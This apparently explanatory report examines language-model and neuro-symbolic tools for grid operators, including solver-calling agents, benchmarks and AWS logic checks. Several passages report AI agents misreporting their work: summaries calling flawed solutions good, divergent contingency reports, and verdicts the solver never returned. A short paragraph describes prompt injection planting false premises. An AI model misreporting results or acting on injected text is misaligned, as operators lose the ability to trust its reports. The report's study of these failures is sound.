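P is real power, which does useful work, and Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth and strongly affects voltage. V is the size of the voltage at a bus, and θ is its angle, which measures how far its wave is ahead of or behind those at other buses. G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines, and the sum covers every bus k, including i.

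No simple formula solves these equations for a whole network. A power-flow solver typically uses the Newton–Raphson method, which starts with a guess for the voltages and angles, calculates the mismatch at each bus, corrects the guess and repeats. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives an example of a 14-bus network that took four rounds.

Engineers often use a faster approximation. They assume that every voltage is at its nominal value, that the lines have no resistance and that the angle differences are small. The power flowing from bus i to bus k then depends only on their angles and the line's reactance, X, which is its opposition to alternating current:

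Pᵢₖ = (θᵢ − θₖ) / Xᵢₖ

This is the "DC" approximation, so called because it resembles the formula for a direct-current circuit. Its equations are linear, so a computer can solve them in one step. But it leaves out reactive power and changes in voltage, so it could not have predicted the high voltage that caused more data centers to disconnect from the grid on 22 July.

A three-bus network is enough to show why the calculation matters. Three lines with equal reactance join the buses in a triangle. A data center at bus 3 draws 300 MW, all the generation is at bus 1, and line 1–3 has a limit of 180 MW.

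Bus 2 has no load or generator, so any power that arrives from bus 1 continues to bus 3. Lines 1–2 and 2–3 therefore carry the same flow and have the same angle difference. The angle difference across line 1–3 is the sum of those two, so line 1–3 carries 200 MW, twice the 100 MW that flows through bus 2. This is 20 MW over the limit of line 1–3.

The operator can fix this by moving some generation to bus 2. Two-thirds of each megawatt from bus 1 takes line 1–3, compared with one-third of each megawatt from bus 2. Moving x MW therefore lowers the flow by x/3:

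200 − x/3 ≤ 180, so x ≥ 60

Moving 60 MW leaves 180 MW on line 1–3, 120 MW on line 2–3 and 60 MW on line 1–2. Moving only 20 MW, the size of the overload, would leave about 193 MW on line 1–3. A current language model could probably solve this small problem by writing out the algebra, but that isn't practical for real networks, which have thousands of buses.

The right answer still leaves the operator with two problems. The first is that the DC approximation ignores reactive power, which adds to the current that heats a line. If line 1–3 carried 60 megavars (the reactive counterpart of megawatts) along with its 180 MW, its total loading would be √(180² + 60²), or about 190 megavolt-amperes. The second is that if line 2–3 failed, line 1–3 would have to carry all 300 MW, wherever the generators were. Operators look for such weaknesses through contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of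 each line or generator in turn. Engineers call the single-failure version N−1.

### Three designs

Many recent systems leave the equations to a solver. The language model translates the operator's question into a structured command, software runs the solver, and the model puts the result into words. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that a solver gives exact answers, while a neural network trained on solved cases gives approximate ones. Utilities also already know their solvers, and an engineer can rerun the same command later. However, the answer can still be wrong if the model mistranslates the question. If it puts the data center at bus 2 in the three-bus example, the solver will correctly calculate 100 MW on line 1–3, and the answer will miss the overload.

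Developers can instead train a neural network to predict the flows and voltages itself. To make it respect physics, they add a penalty for breaking the power-flow equations:

training loss = prediction error + λ × power mismatch

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a mismatch. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, point out that such penalties encourage physically possible answers without guaranteeing them. Suppose the true flow on line 1–3 is 181 MW and the network predicts 179 MW. An average error of 2 MW would be excellent, but here it makes an overloaded line look safe. Developers can add a layer that forces every answer to satisfy the equations, but this requires more computation and makes the system more complicated.

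Neural solvers are attractive because they are fast. GENCO, a neural solver from IBM, Hydro-Québec and university researchers, runs up to 30 times faster than Newton–Raphson on large grids. It takes about twice as long as the DC approximation but also estimates voltages and reactive power. This combination of speed and detail would be valuable for screening thousands of possible failures. But Puech and colleagues warn that neural solvers can perform much worse when the grid differs from their training data, and few training sets are likely to contain a sudden loss of 3,800 MW. They also say that some published speed comparisons run the neural network on a graphics processor but the conventional solver on only one processor core.

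Another safeguard is a checker, separate software that accepts or rejects the learned model's proposed action before the operator sees it. If the model proposes moving 20 MW in the three-bus example, a power-flow check finds 193 MW on line 1–3 and rejects the proposal. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses the same idea for scoring. A program recalculates the engineering quantities and tests the limits, and the model gets no credit for its explanation. The checker can be a power-flow solver for physical limits or a logic solver for operating rules.

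With a checker, the source of the proposal matters less, so developers can replace the language model without rebuilding the checker. But a checker tests only the conditions its developers included. In the example, unless it tested the failure of line 2–3, it would accept moving 60 MW even though that failure would overload line 1–3. It would also accept moving 150 MW, which is feasible but may cost far more than necessary.

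| Design | What calculates the flows | What it can guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model calls a solver | The solver | A correct calculation for the inputs it receives | The model can send wrong inputs or misreport the result |
| Neural network trained with physics | The network | Nothing, unless a layer enforces the equations | Errors can grow in unfamiliar conditions |
| Model proposes and a checker decides | The checker, for each proposal | Accepted proposals pass every included test | It misses whatever the tests leave out |

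Developers can combine these designs. Mathur (2026), in *Thinking fast and slow*, suggests using a learned model to pick out the failures most worth studying and a full simulation to analyze them. Mathur works for Siemens Grid Software, which sells tools of this kind, and the paper reports no trial of the idea. The division is still sensible, because a poor estimate from the learned model can't by itself make the simulation's results wrong, though it can cause a dangerous failure to be left out of the simulation.

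After an event like July's, voltage advice needs an AC solver, because neither a plain language model nor the DC approximation can supply it reliably. Redispatch could start with the DC approximation and finish with an AC check. The case for a neural solver is strongest before a fault, when a tool might need to compare thousands of combinations of line failures and data center responses.

### Whether calling a solver is enough

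Under the strict definition, a language model that calls a power-flow solver isn't neuro-symbolic. The solver finds numbers that satisfy a set of equations, but it doesn't combine a logic with learned weights over possible states. De Smet and De Raedt deliberately use this narrower definition, and note that the computer scientist Henry Kautz described six kinds of integration, some much looser than others. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies AlphaGo, the Go-playing program in which neural networks guided a conventional search, as neuro-symbolic. By that standard, a language model that directs a solver could reasonably be called neuro-symbolic too.

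A grid tool could also meet the strict definition by combining learned estimates and physics in one inference. De Smet and De Raedt allow logics that contain linear arithmetic, and the DC power-flow equations are linear. Suppose a neural network estimates the probability that each line in the triangle is in service, while meters show 200 MW on line 1–3 and 100 MW on line 2–3. If line 1–2 were out, line 1–3 would carry all 300 MW. The equations and the meter readings together rule out that state, whatever probability the network gave it.

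The loose definition is a problem because it would also include a chatbot with a calculator. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) says the field aims for guarantees of correct reasoning as well as good benchmark scores. A solver call guarantees only one step, but the operator needs the whole answer to be right. The neuro-symbolic label is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and anyone judging the AWS tools would learn more from knowing which component can overrule which.

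PNNL's announcement says that a useful tool would have to be "trained with knowledge about how electricity is generated and how it flows", which sounds more like a neural network trained with physics than a language model that calls a solver. But the announcement is a press release and may use "trained" loosely, so it doesn't settle which approach PNNL means.

### From ChatGrid and eGridGPT to PNNL's twenty uses

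PNNL's work with language models goes back at least to ChatGrid, which let users ask questions in plain English, such as the capacity of the five largest wind generators in the western grid. According to PNNL's *ChatGrid™* (2024), the language model received the database's column labels but not its data. The model wrote a query in SQL, a standard database language, and ChatGrid ran the query and mapped the results. This kept sensitive grid data away from a public model, although the released version used only synthetic data. ChatGrid displayed results from a separate grid simulator and did not calculate power flows to answer questions.

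One of its developers, Shrirang Abhyankar, later worked on a related tool for studying heat waves and cold snaps. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tool wrote correct SQL for all 64 test questions and returned a correct final result for 63. In the one failure, the model cut its output short. The questions were of only two types, each repeated for 16 regions and two kinds of weather, so the test is weak evidence of how well the tool would handle the variety of questions operators might ask.

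In May 2024, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, proposed a more ambitious system in *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). A language model would read procedures and suggest actions, and a physics-based digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid) would test them. A human operator would make the final decision, because the software could not carry out its suggestions and had no legal accountability.

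The only case study was much narrower and didn't test whether eGridGPT could advise an operator. Real-time and planning models often have different names for the same equipment, and the researchers used a small language model for the useful clerical work of matching them. They then simulated a past event on the converted model, and the results closely followed those from the control room's own model. By June 2026, slides by Choi showed a related alarm tool, SEA-IT, which runs on local computers.

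Chen and Anderson (2025) of PNNL proposed twenty uses for language models in *Connecting Minds*, focusing on those that utilities could realistically deploy. There are five in each of four areas: power system operations, asset management, planning and analytics, and energy management and protection systems. The report gives objectives, an approach, and example inputs and outputs for each use. *Connecting Minds* is probably the May 2025 report that PNNL mentions in its announcement, but the announcement gives no title and the report's page is dated 6 August 2025.

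Chen and Anderson list calls to computational software among the abilities that set language models apart from earlier grid AI. So PNNL was already considering models that call solvers before it presented neuro-symbolic AI as a remedy for language models' errors. In November 2025, PNNL's Yousu Chen, who is probably the report's first author, gave a talk on tools the laboratory had developed since. *Advancing Power System Analytics and Management with LLM-Powered Solutions* (Chen, 2025) lists data extraction, visualization, scenario generation and decision support among their uses.

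### GridMind

Argonne National Laboratory built one of the clearest examples of a language model that calls a solver. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes four agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan steps and run tools. One plans the work and another coordinates it. The third handles optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator schedule that satisfies the power-flow equations and the grid's limits. The fourth runs contingency analysis.

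GridMind is meant to take its numbers from pandapower, an open-source solver. It stores the results in fixed fields, such as total cost and lowest voltage, and the model is instructed never to invent a solver result. Software then checks that the solver found a solution and that the power mismatch is below 0.0001 in normalized units. If the check fails, GridMind tries different settings or another method, or asks the user for clarification.

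Jin and colleagues tested six models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet) on standard test networks of 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. All six succeeded every time at optimal power flow on the 118-bus network. This is good evidence that they could call the right function for a standard request, but weaker evidence about how they would perform in operations, where the network changes and requests are less tidy.

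In the harder contingency test, the researchers asked each model for the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network. The models took between 25 and 93 seconds. Five models chose the same lines and reported a worst loading of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini chose four of those lines and one other, and reported 165 percent.

Jin and colleagues say that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the other models missed, and they attribute the difference mainly to the models' designs and training. But the solver is deterministic, so with the same settings, a full set of outages should always give the same worst loading. Either five models overlooked the worst case, or GPT-5 Mini ran a different study or misreported the result. The researchers had no reference answer for this test, but a short conventional program could have supplied one, at least for the worst loading, by simulating all 186 line and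 transformer outages.

In a sample log, GridMind reported that it had solved the 118-bus case with 4,242 MW of load but only 3,868 MW of generation. A real grid could not run 374 MW short. GridMind's reply flagged the gap and suggested checking it, but still described the quality of the solution as good. The paper lists 54 generators for this network and the log shows only 53, so the total probably left one out. If so, the solver's answer was probably fine and the summary was wrong.

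In the same log, the most heavily loaded line is at 3.97 percent of its limit. Losing one line is very unlikely to raise another from 4 to 137 percent, so the two tests probably used different line limits. An operator who saw both answers could not tell which limits were right.

In *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's feature article on the project, coauthor Kibaek Kim says that all numerical results come from tested tools and are "verified before they're shared with the user." The log shows that this assurance can mean little when the verification doesn't cover the summary. The article also describes an agent that uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricane damage, similar to one of PNNL's example emergencies, but gives no results for the agent.

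### PFAgent

*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has two PNNL coauthors, adds more safeguards around the language model. It connects the model to ANDES, another open-source solver. PFAgent first identifies the network and the type of study, then retrieves pages from the ANDES manual, example code and a list of the network's equipment names. The model writes a Python program, software checks it, and ANDES runs it.

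The researchers tested it on 100 conversations of three requests each, using networks with at most 39 buses. A conversation passed only if every request earned full marks, which included matching an independent calculation to within 0.0001. The plain language model passed none. Its programs scored 84 percent for correct use of ANDES commands, but none ran successfully. A version with extra training on ANDES examples passed 58 percent, and the versions with retrieval passed 100 percent, with or without the extra training.

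The researchers conclude that retrieval explains the difference in scores. It probably explains much of it, but the versions with retrieval also skipped the language model for recognized requests and filled in a program template instead. The published scores don't separate the two effects. The templates may be more useful to a control room than retrieval, since a fixed program for a common study is easier to approve than new code each time.

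The researchers then added 64 harder conversations. The pass rate fell to 60.98 percent, or 100 of 164, which is what it would be if PFAgent had failed every new one. Most of the failures came from contingency studies in which the program was correct in meaning but not in the form the scoring rules expected. PFAgent sorts failures by cause and adds instructions for later sessions. After that update, it passed all 164. Because the corrections came from these same conversations, the score shows that PFAgent can fix known problems, but not how it would handle new ones.

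### How these systems fail

A language model can choose a poor tool and then use it without error. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could find the 20 most damaging pairs of line failures among 1,035 pairs on a 39-bus network. Each model could run an exact check on only 80 pairs, so it needed a good way to choose them. A simple program that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52 percent of the worst pairs. The best language model, GPT-5.5, found 30 percent. Qwen3.5 used all 80 checks without an error but found only 8 percent, about the same as random selection, because it relied on the weaker of the two ranking tools available.

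These results use the DC approximation on eight variants of one small network, and newer models may do better. They still suggest that in any trial, the tool should have to beat both a simple conventional program and an unaided language model.

Wrong inputs can be hard to notice. The model Command-R wrote line identifiers in the wrong format about 51 times per run, and the benchmark's software repaired them because the meaning was clear. But if a model names the wrong line and that line exists, the solver will run normally and raise no error. Researchers found that models sometimes guessed equipment identifiers, and that confusing a built-in test network with a user's uploaded file was a common cause of failure. A control room faces a similar risk when its saved planning case and live network have nearly the same name.

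The solver can also fail to find a solution. *RestoreBench* (2026) tested whether models could make changes that would let the solver finish in 46 such cases on the 118-bus network. Some attempts never reached a solution, while others ended in invalid actions, malformed output or timeouts. Using several agents raised the cost without consistently improving the results. On a live grid, a failed calculation may come from bad data or mean that the grid is close to voltage collapse. A tool should report the failure, because a plausible estimate from the language model could hide either problem.

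Models can also misread correct results. McGuinness, of the Electric Power Research Institute's European arm, tested how well language models could read the engineering information needed for protection settings. All of the models made errors, though none invented values. One extracted the right information but attached it to the wrong location. Signs can also cause errors. If a solver lists the flow from bus 3 to bus 1 as −200 MW, a careless test for "less than 180" will pass an overloaded line.

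Some models do the analysis but fail to report the results. In the line-failure test, Command-R found 13 percent of the worst pairs but reported only 2 percent, because it submitted its results in one of eight runs. None of the language models tried to fix the problems by moving generation, although they had a tool for it. Mylonas and colleagues also score "false-safe" conclusions, in which a system leaves out a dangerous case or calls it safe without evidence. These are harder to catch than a mistaken warning, because an operator who sees no warning has no reason to check.

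If each step of a ten-step study is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, the whole study is right only about 82 percent of the time. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors can accumulate this way, and that developers have so far made limited use of formal verification and of monitoring while a system runs.

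A checker catches more of these errors if it doesn't get its data from the language model. It should take breaker positions, loads and line limits directly from the control system, and compare the final wording with the solver's stored results. If the model supplies the data for both the proposal and the check, the same wrong line number can appear in both, and the checker will miss it.

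## Writing operating rules in logic and checking the advice

AWS already sells a tool, Automated Reasoning checks, that checks a language model's answers against rules written in ordinary language, such as a refund policy or a safety procedure. It is part of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The tool translates the rules and the answer into logic, and a solver then tests whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS released it for general use in August 2025, and it is the company's best-documented neuro-symbolic tool.

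PNNL has not said which AWS tools it uses, so any link between this product and the project is an inference. The project could be using other AWS tools instead. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, also mentions neuro-symbolic work on Kiro, a coding tool, and Nova, a family of AI models. AWS's *Intelligent alarm management for power and utilities using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool for power control rooms, where tracing an event to its cause typically takes 25 to 40 minutes.

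### From a written procedure to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the method behind the checks. A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives more detail.

A utility would start by uploading a document, such as its procedure for relieving overloaded lines. Software splits the text into passages, and a language model turns each one into variables and rules. If the model writes a rule with faulty syntax, the software sends the rule back for repair. The software then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. AWS calls the result a policy.

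An engineer reviews the policy next. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences that support it and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much of the document the policy represents and one for how faithfully it does so. The engineer can also edit the variables' descriptions, which AWS considers the most important factor in translating answers correctly. For example, "Generation moved from bus 1 to bus 2, in megawatts" is a much better description than "Generation moved".

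The engineer then tests the policy. The solver can generate situations that the rules allow, and the engineer marks any that should be impossible. A failure in this test suggests an error in the rules. The engineer can also write question-and-answer pairs, each with an expected verdict, but a failure there may come from either the rules or the translation.

Once the policy is in use, several language models independently translate each new answer into premises, which are the facts it takes as given, and claims. The solver compares the translations. In the default setup that An and colleagues describe, all three must agree before the solver checks the claims against the rules. There are seven possible verdicts:

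| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | "Moving 60 MW to bus 2 keeps line 1–3 within its limit" |
| Invalid | They prove the claim false | "Moving 40 MW to bus 2 keeps line 1–3 within its limit" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "Moving some generation to bus 2 keeps line 1–3 within its limit" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "With 40 MW moved and the flow still at 200 MW, line 1–3 is within its limit" |
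| Translation ambiguous | The translations differ too much | "Moving 60 MW there keeps it within its limit" |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | "Rain is likely this evening" |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds processing limits | A plan that covers hundreds of lines |

The checks only return a verdict, which the surrounding application has to handle. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends sending a failed answer back to the language model with the rules it broke, usually for no more than two to five rounds. AWS suggests showing the best version with a warning if none passes, and showing an answer unchecked if none of it matches the policy. These suggestions suit a customer chatbot better than a control room, where a busy operator may miss the warning. A grid tool should hold back such advice or mark it clearly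 as unchecked.

A setup mistake can also turn the checks off. Two of the three ways to call the checks require the developer to tag the text to be checked. If the tags are missing, the request still succeeds and the answer goes through unchecked. The only sign is a usage count of zero, so the application should treat that count as a failure.

### The limit on line 1–3 in SMT-LIB

In the three-bus network, moving generation from bus 1 to bus 2 lowers the flow on line 1–3 by a third of the amount moved. The flow starts at 200 MW and must not exceed 180 MW. SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, can express this in six lines:

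```
(declare-const shiftMW Real)
(declare-const flow13 Real)
(declare-const withinLimit Bool)
(assert (= flow13 (- 200.0 (/ shiftMW 3.0))))
(assert (=> (<= flow13 180.0) withinLimit))
(assert (=> (> flow13 180.0) (not withinLimit)))
```

Each operator comes before the things it acts on, so `(<= flow13 180.0)` means the flow is at most 180 MW. The arrow `=>` means "if the first part is true, so is the second". The first assertion calculates the flow, and the other two express the operating rule.

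An SMT solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Suppose the advice is "Moving 40 MW to bus 2 keeps line 1–3 within its limit". The premise is that `shiftMW` equals 40, and the claim is `withinLimit`. The first assertion puts the flow at 186.7 MW, so the last one makes `withinLimit` false. No set of values can make the claim true, so the verdict is Invalid.

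If the advice is to move 60 MW, the flow is exactly 180 MW. To prove that the line is within its limit, the solver assumes that it is not and searches for values that fit. The second assertion rules out all such values, so the verdict is Valid.

Small changes to the rule would change these verdicts. If the engineer wrote only the last assertion, moving 40 MW would still fail, but moving 60 MW would be Satisfiable, because no rule would make a flow of 180 MW sufficient. If the engineer instead stated the limit as a plain fact, `(assert (<= flow13 180.0))`, moving 40 MW would contradict the policy itself and the verdict would be Impossible, which can also mean that the policy has conflicting rules. AWS's documentation warns about this.

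The tool should also make the language model include a claim about what each action will achieve. The instruction "Move 40 MW to bus 2" contains no such claim, and these rules neither require nor forbid the move, so a faithful translation could come back as Satisfiable.

This example doesn't really need a solver, because one line of ordinary code could compare 186.7 with 180. Logic is more useful when many rules interact. An and colleagues tested an airline policy that refused refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. The checks returned "Impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. Operating procedures can conflict in the same way, with a general limit on one page and an emergency exception on another. Finding such a conflict before an emergency would be worthwhile even if operators never used the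 tool for live advice.

### Valid proofs of bad advice

The solver guarantees that a verdict follows from the rules and the translated text. It doesn't guarantee that either matches the real grid. In the three-bus network, a correct proof could support bad advice in several ways:

- The translation is wrong. The advice is to move 40 MW but the translation records 60, so the checks approve it although 186.7 MW would flow.
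- The rule is out of date. During a heat wave the utility lowers the limit to 170 MW, which requires moving 90 MW, but the policy still has 180 and the checks approve 60.
- A rule is missing. The policy doesn't cover the failure of line 2–3, which would overload line 1–3.
- The measurement is wrong. The data center is drawing 330 MW instead of 300, so moving 60 MW leaves 200 MW on the line.

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same limit in a program that solves Sudoku from images. A neural network reads the digits and a solver fills in the grid. The completed grid always obeys the rules of Sudoku, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver solves a different puzzle from the one in the image.

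A verdict can also cover only part of an answer. Suppose the model writes, "Moving 60 MW to bus 2 is enough because line 2–3 is back in service". If the policy has no variable for the status of line 2–3, the checks can return Valid without testing whether the line is back in service. The checks do list any text they could not translate, which AWS advises treating as a warning.

Automated Reasoning checks accept only ordinary text, so a developer would have to write the control system's readings into a sentence. Language models would then translate that sentence back into numbers. The checks return the translated premises, so the tool can compare them with the original readings before it shows a verdict.

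### Why AC power flow needs a physics solver

The flow calculation above is short because it uses the linear DC approximation. The AC equations also contain sines and cosines. According to An and colleagues, the checks support addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, but not sine or cosine.

Engineers can remove the sines and cosines by describing each voltage with two components instead of a size and an angle. The equations then contain only sums and products, which the language allows, but they would still be impractical to check. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that non-linear arithmetic can cause a timeout or a "Too complex" result, and a real network has thousands of these equations.

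Putting sine and cosine back would make the problem harder in principle, since no algorithm can decide every statement that combines ordinary arithmetic on real numbers with sines. Solving power flow is easier because it only requires finding one set of voltages that fits the given inputs to within a small tolerance, not proving something about all possible voltages.

So the power-flow solver should calculate the flows, and the logic solver should check them against the rules. The verdict then depends on the accuracy of the calculated flows. To include reactive power, the rule can compare the sum of the squares of real and reactive power with the square of the line's limit. A line carrying 180 MW and 60 megavars with a limit of 180 megavolt-amperes is overloaded, because 180² + 60² exceeds 180².

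### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the post that launched the product, doesn't explain how AWS measured the figure in its title. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) words the claim differently, as "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". The closest published measurement is the one by Bayless and colleagues, who reported more than 99 percent "soundness". An and colleagues define the term this way:

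soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

A checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining can raise the score, and they report several other measures.

The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents. The answers were correct in 377 pairs. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim. They checked each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, using policies that no one had corrected by hand.

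| Answers checked | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,131 correct | 169 | 962 |
| 558 not correct | 10 | 548 |

The checks wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4 percent. But they approved only 15 percent of the correct answers, so AWS's phrase about "detecting correct responses" is misleading as a description of this test. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent.

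An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how often a request will get a wrong approval. An operator looking at approved advice instead wants to know how likely that advice is to be wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about 1 in 18. The rate on a grid could be higher or lower, partly because it depends on how often the language model itself is wrong.

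The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, judge the same answers without a solver. It approved 622 correct answers, nearly four times as many as the checks did, and 49 wrong ones, about five times as many. Its approvals were wrong 7 percent of the time, compared with nearly 6 percent for the checks. The checks' lower error rate is a small advantage given how many more correct answers they failed to approve, but each of their approvals comes with the supporting rules, which an engineer can audit. Newer language models would probably change the results for both methods.

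Human review helped in a smaller test on the airline's refund policy. After several person-hours of corrections, the number of correct answers the checks approved rose from 11 to 20 of 44, and the number of incorrect answers they approved fell from two to none of 18. Eighteen incorrect answers are too few to show that wrong approvals are rare, because a checker that approved 15 percent of incorrect answers would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of approving none of them.

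Rewriting can recover some of the rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that passed the checks from 9 to 46 percent. This increase isn't independent evidence that the new answers were right, because the rewriting used feedback from the same checks.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. An initial check and another after each of three rewrites would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the model's writing time. That is too slow for the first moments after a load transfer, but acceptable for planning how load should return. A smaller model could be faster. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) reports a median translation time of 4.0 seconds with a small model trained for the task, down from 16.7 seconds with Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a logic benchmark, however,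 the small model's first translation was correct only 44 percent of the time.

Nearly all the researchers behind the 99 percent figure work for AWS, and their expanded test set isn't public. They report no results from grid procedures. An and colleagues say numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human review, and a utility's operating manual is likely to contain many of each.

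### Finding translation errors

The checks look for mistranslations by comparing what different language models write, so they miss any mistake the models share. Testing the verdicts may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose the models all wrongly write the limit on line 1–3 as 185 MW. Moving 40 MW would still fail and moving 60 MW would still pass, as expected. But moving 50 MW would also pass, even though it leaves 183.3 MW on the line, which is over the correct limit.

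Singh, Ganguly and colleagues studied this kind of error in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026). Five of the eight researchers work at AWS. The team collected 950 translations of 197 problems, including 260 wrong ones that gave the same verdict as a correct reference. They then scored each detection method by how reliably it ranked correct translations above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

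The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5 because the verdicts were identical. A vote among five translations scored 0.863, and a language model trained to spot the errors scored 0.961. In a related test on 488 translations, turning the logic back into English and comparing it with the original scored 0.578. The trained model looks like a useful addition to voting, but its score fell as low as 0.642 on unfamiliar styles of logic.

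Repeated translation can also expose vague rules. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. The solver found that the translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning. One requirement gave a temperature range without making clear whether the end points were allowed. The 60 MW case raises the same question because it leaves exactly 180 MW on line 1–3. The case passes if the procedure means "at most 180" and fails if it means "below 180". The language model rewrote all 12 requirements until the translations agreed, but only an engineer can confirm that it chose the intended meaning.

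Hall and Eiers also tested what kind of feedback helps a model correct itself. On 65 questions about what the machine must do, 55.4 percent of answers passed the solver without feedback. The share rose to 80.0 percent when the model saw which requirements it had broken, and to 98.5 percent when it also saw a counterexample. This suggests that a grid tool should return the broken rule along with a counterexample, such as "moving 40 MW leaves 186.7 MW on line 1–3."

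A more worrying problem is that translators sometimes fix the mistakes they are supposed to preserve. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps in students' mathematical proofs, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls one form of this "silent correction", in which a false statement becomes a true one. If a language model's advice is to move 40 MW when 60 MW is needed, a translator might correct the figure to 60, and the wrong advice would pass the checks. A test team can look for this by submitting advice it knows is wrong and checking whether the error survives translation.

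*Know Your Limits* (2026) found two other errors in tests of legal reasoning. Translations added assumptions that were not in the text, and language models reported verdicts that the solver had not returned. Developers can prevent false verdict reports by having software copy the verdict directly from the solver. Added assumptions are harder to prevent because they can look like ordinary background knowledge.

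Newer models seem to make few errors on precise text. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), a detector flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's translations of 1.8 percent of 626 math problems. The detector can't catch every error, and operating procedures are usually less precise than math problems, so the error rate in a control room could be much higher.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* and found no work that explicitly evaluates the choice of variables. This choice can determine what a policy is able to check. For example, a policy with a single variable for "within its limit" can't distinguish a line's normal limit from the higher limit that may apply briefly in an emergency.

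AWS has automated some of the repair work. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one tool that changes a policy until it passes its tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguity. These tools could save engineers a lot of time. But if a test has the wrong expected answer, the first tool could change a correct rule to match it. An engineer should review each change and keep some tests out of the refinement process.

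### Document limits and government cloud regions

AWS limits each source document to 5 MB and 50,000 characters, though users can split longer documents and merge the resulting rules. It recommends a separate policy for each subject. At launch, one guardrail (a set of checks an application applies to a model's output) could use at most two policies. A utility with many procedures might need several guardrails, and could then miss conflicts between rules in different policies.

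The checks work only in US English. They also need a complete answer, so an operator could not read checked advice while the model is still writing it. They don't detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions or false information in text that a model reads. If an attacker inserts a false statement that line 2–3 is in service, the solver can accept it as a premise. This matters because one of PNNL's example emergencies is a cyberattack.

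AWS runs separate cloud regions, called GovCloud, for US government agencies and other customers with sensitive data. AWS's documents conflict on whether the checks are available there. *Customer managed KMS keys now available for Automated Reasoning checks* (2025) lists GovCloud among the supported regions. The June 2026 Sydney announcement lists Sydney, three standard US regions and three European regions, but not GovCloud. The user guide also omits GovCloud. AWS confirms that Bedrock itself runs in both GovCloud regions, but doesn't mention the checks. A customer that needs GovCloud should ask AWS before designing a tool around the checks.

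AWS explains that software in GovCloud can also call Bedrock in a standard region, but the customer has to decide whether its compliance rules allow that. PNNL has not said which regions it will use or whether its grid data has to stay in GovCloud.

### The PwC outage case

AWS's launch post includes one example from the power industry, an outage management system that AWS developed with the consulting firm PwC. The system drafts standard procedures, checks response plans against a utility's policies, and creates workflows with target response times based on the outage's severity. If a check returns Invalid or Satisfiable, the system uses the result to rewrite the plan.

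AWS says the result is "faster response times, improved accuracy, and better outcomes", but gives no numbers in the post to support this. It doesn't name a utility or report how many plans the system checked, how many it wrongly approved, or how long outages lasted before and after. PwC was AWS's launch partner for the product, so its praise in the post isn't independent evidence. The case shows that AWS sees a use for the checks at utilities, but it doesn't show that they work well there.

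An AWS case study of Amazon's own delivery business gives at least a starting point for comparison. Before the company used the checks, an engineer spent about eight hours reviewing the electrical design of each vehicle charger installation. This work suits the checks better than an emergency does, because the standards are already written and a 15-second delay hardly matters. The closest equivalent in a control room may be reviewing requests to take equipment out of service. A tool could check each request against the written rules, while a physics solver calculates the effect on power flows.

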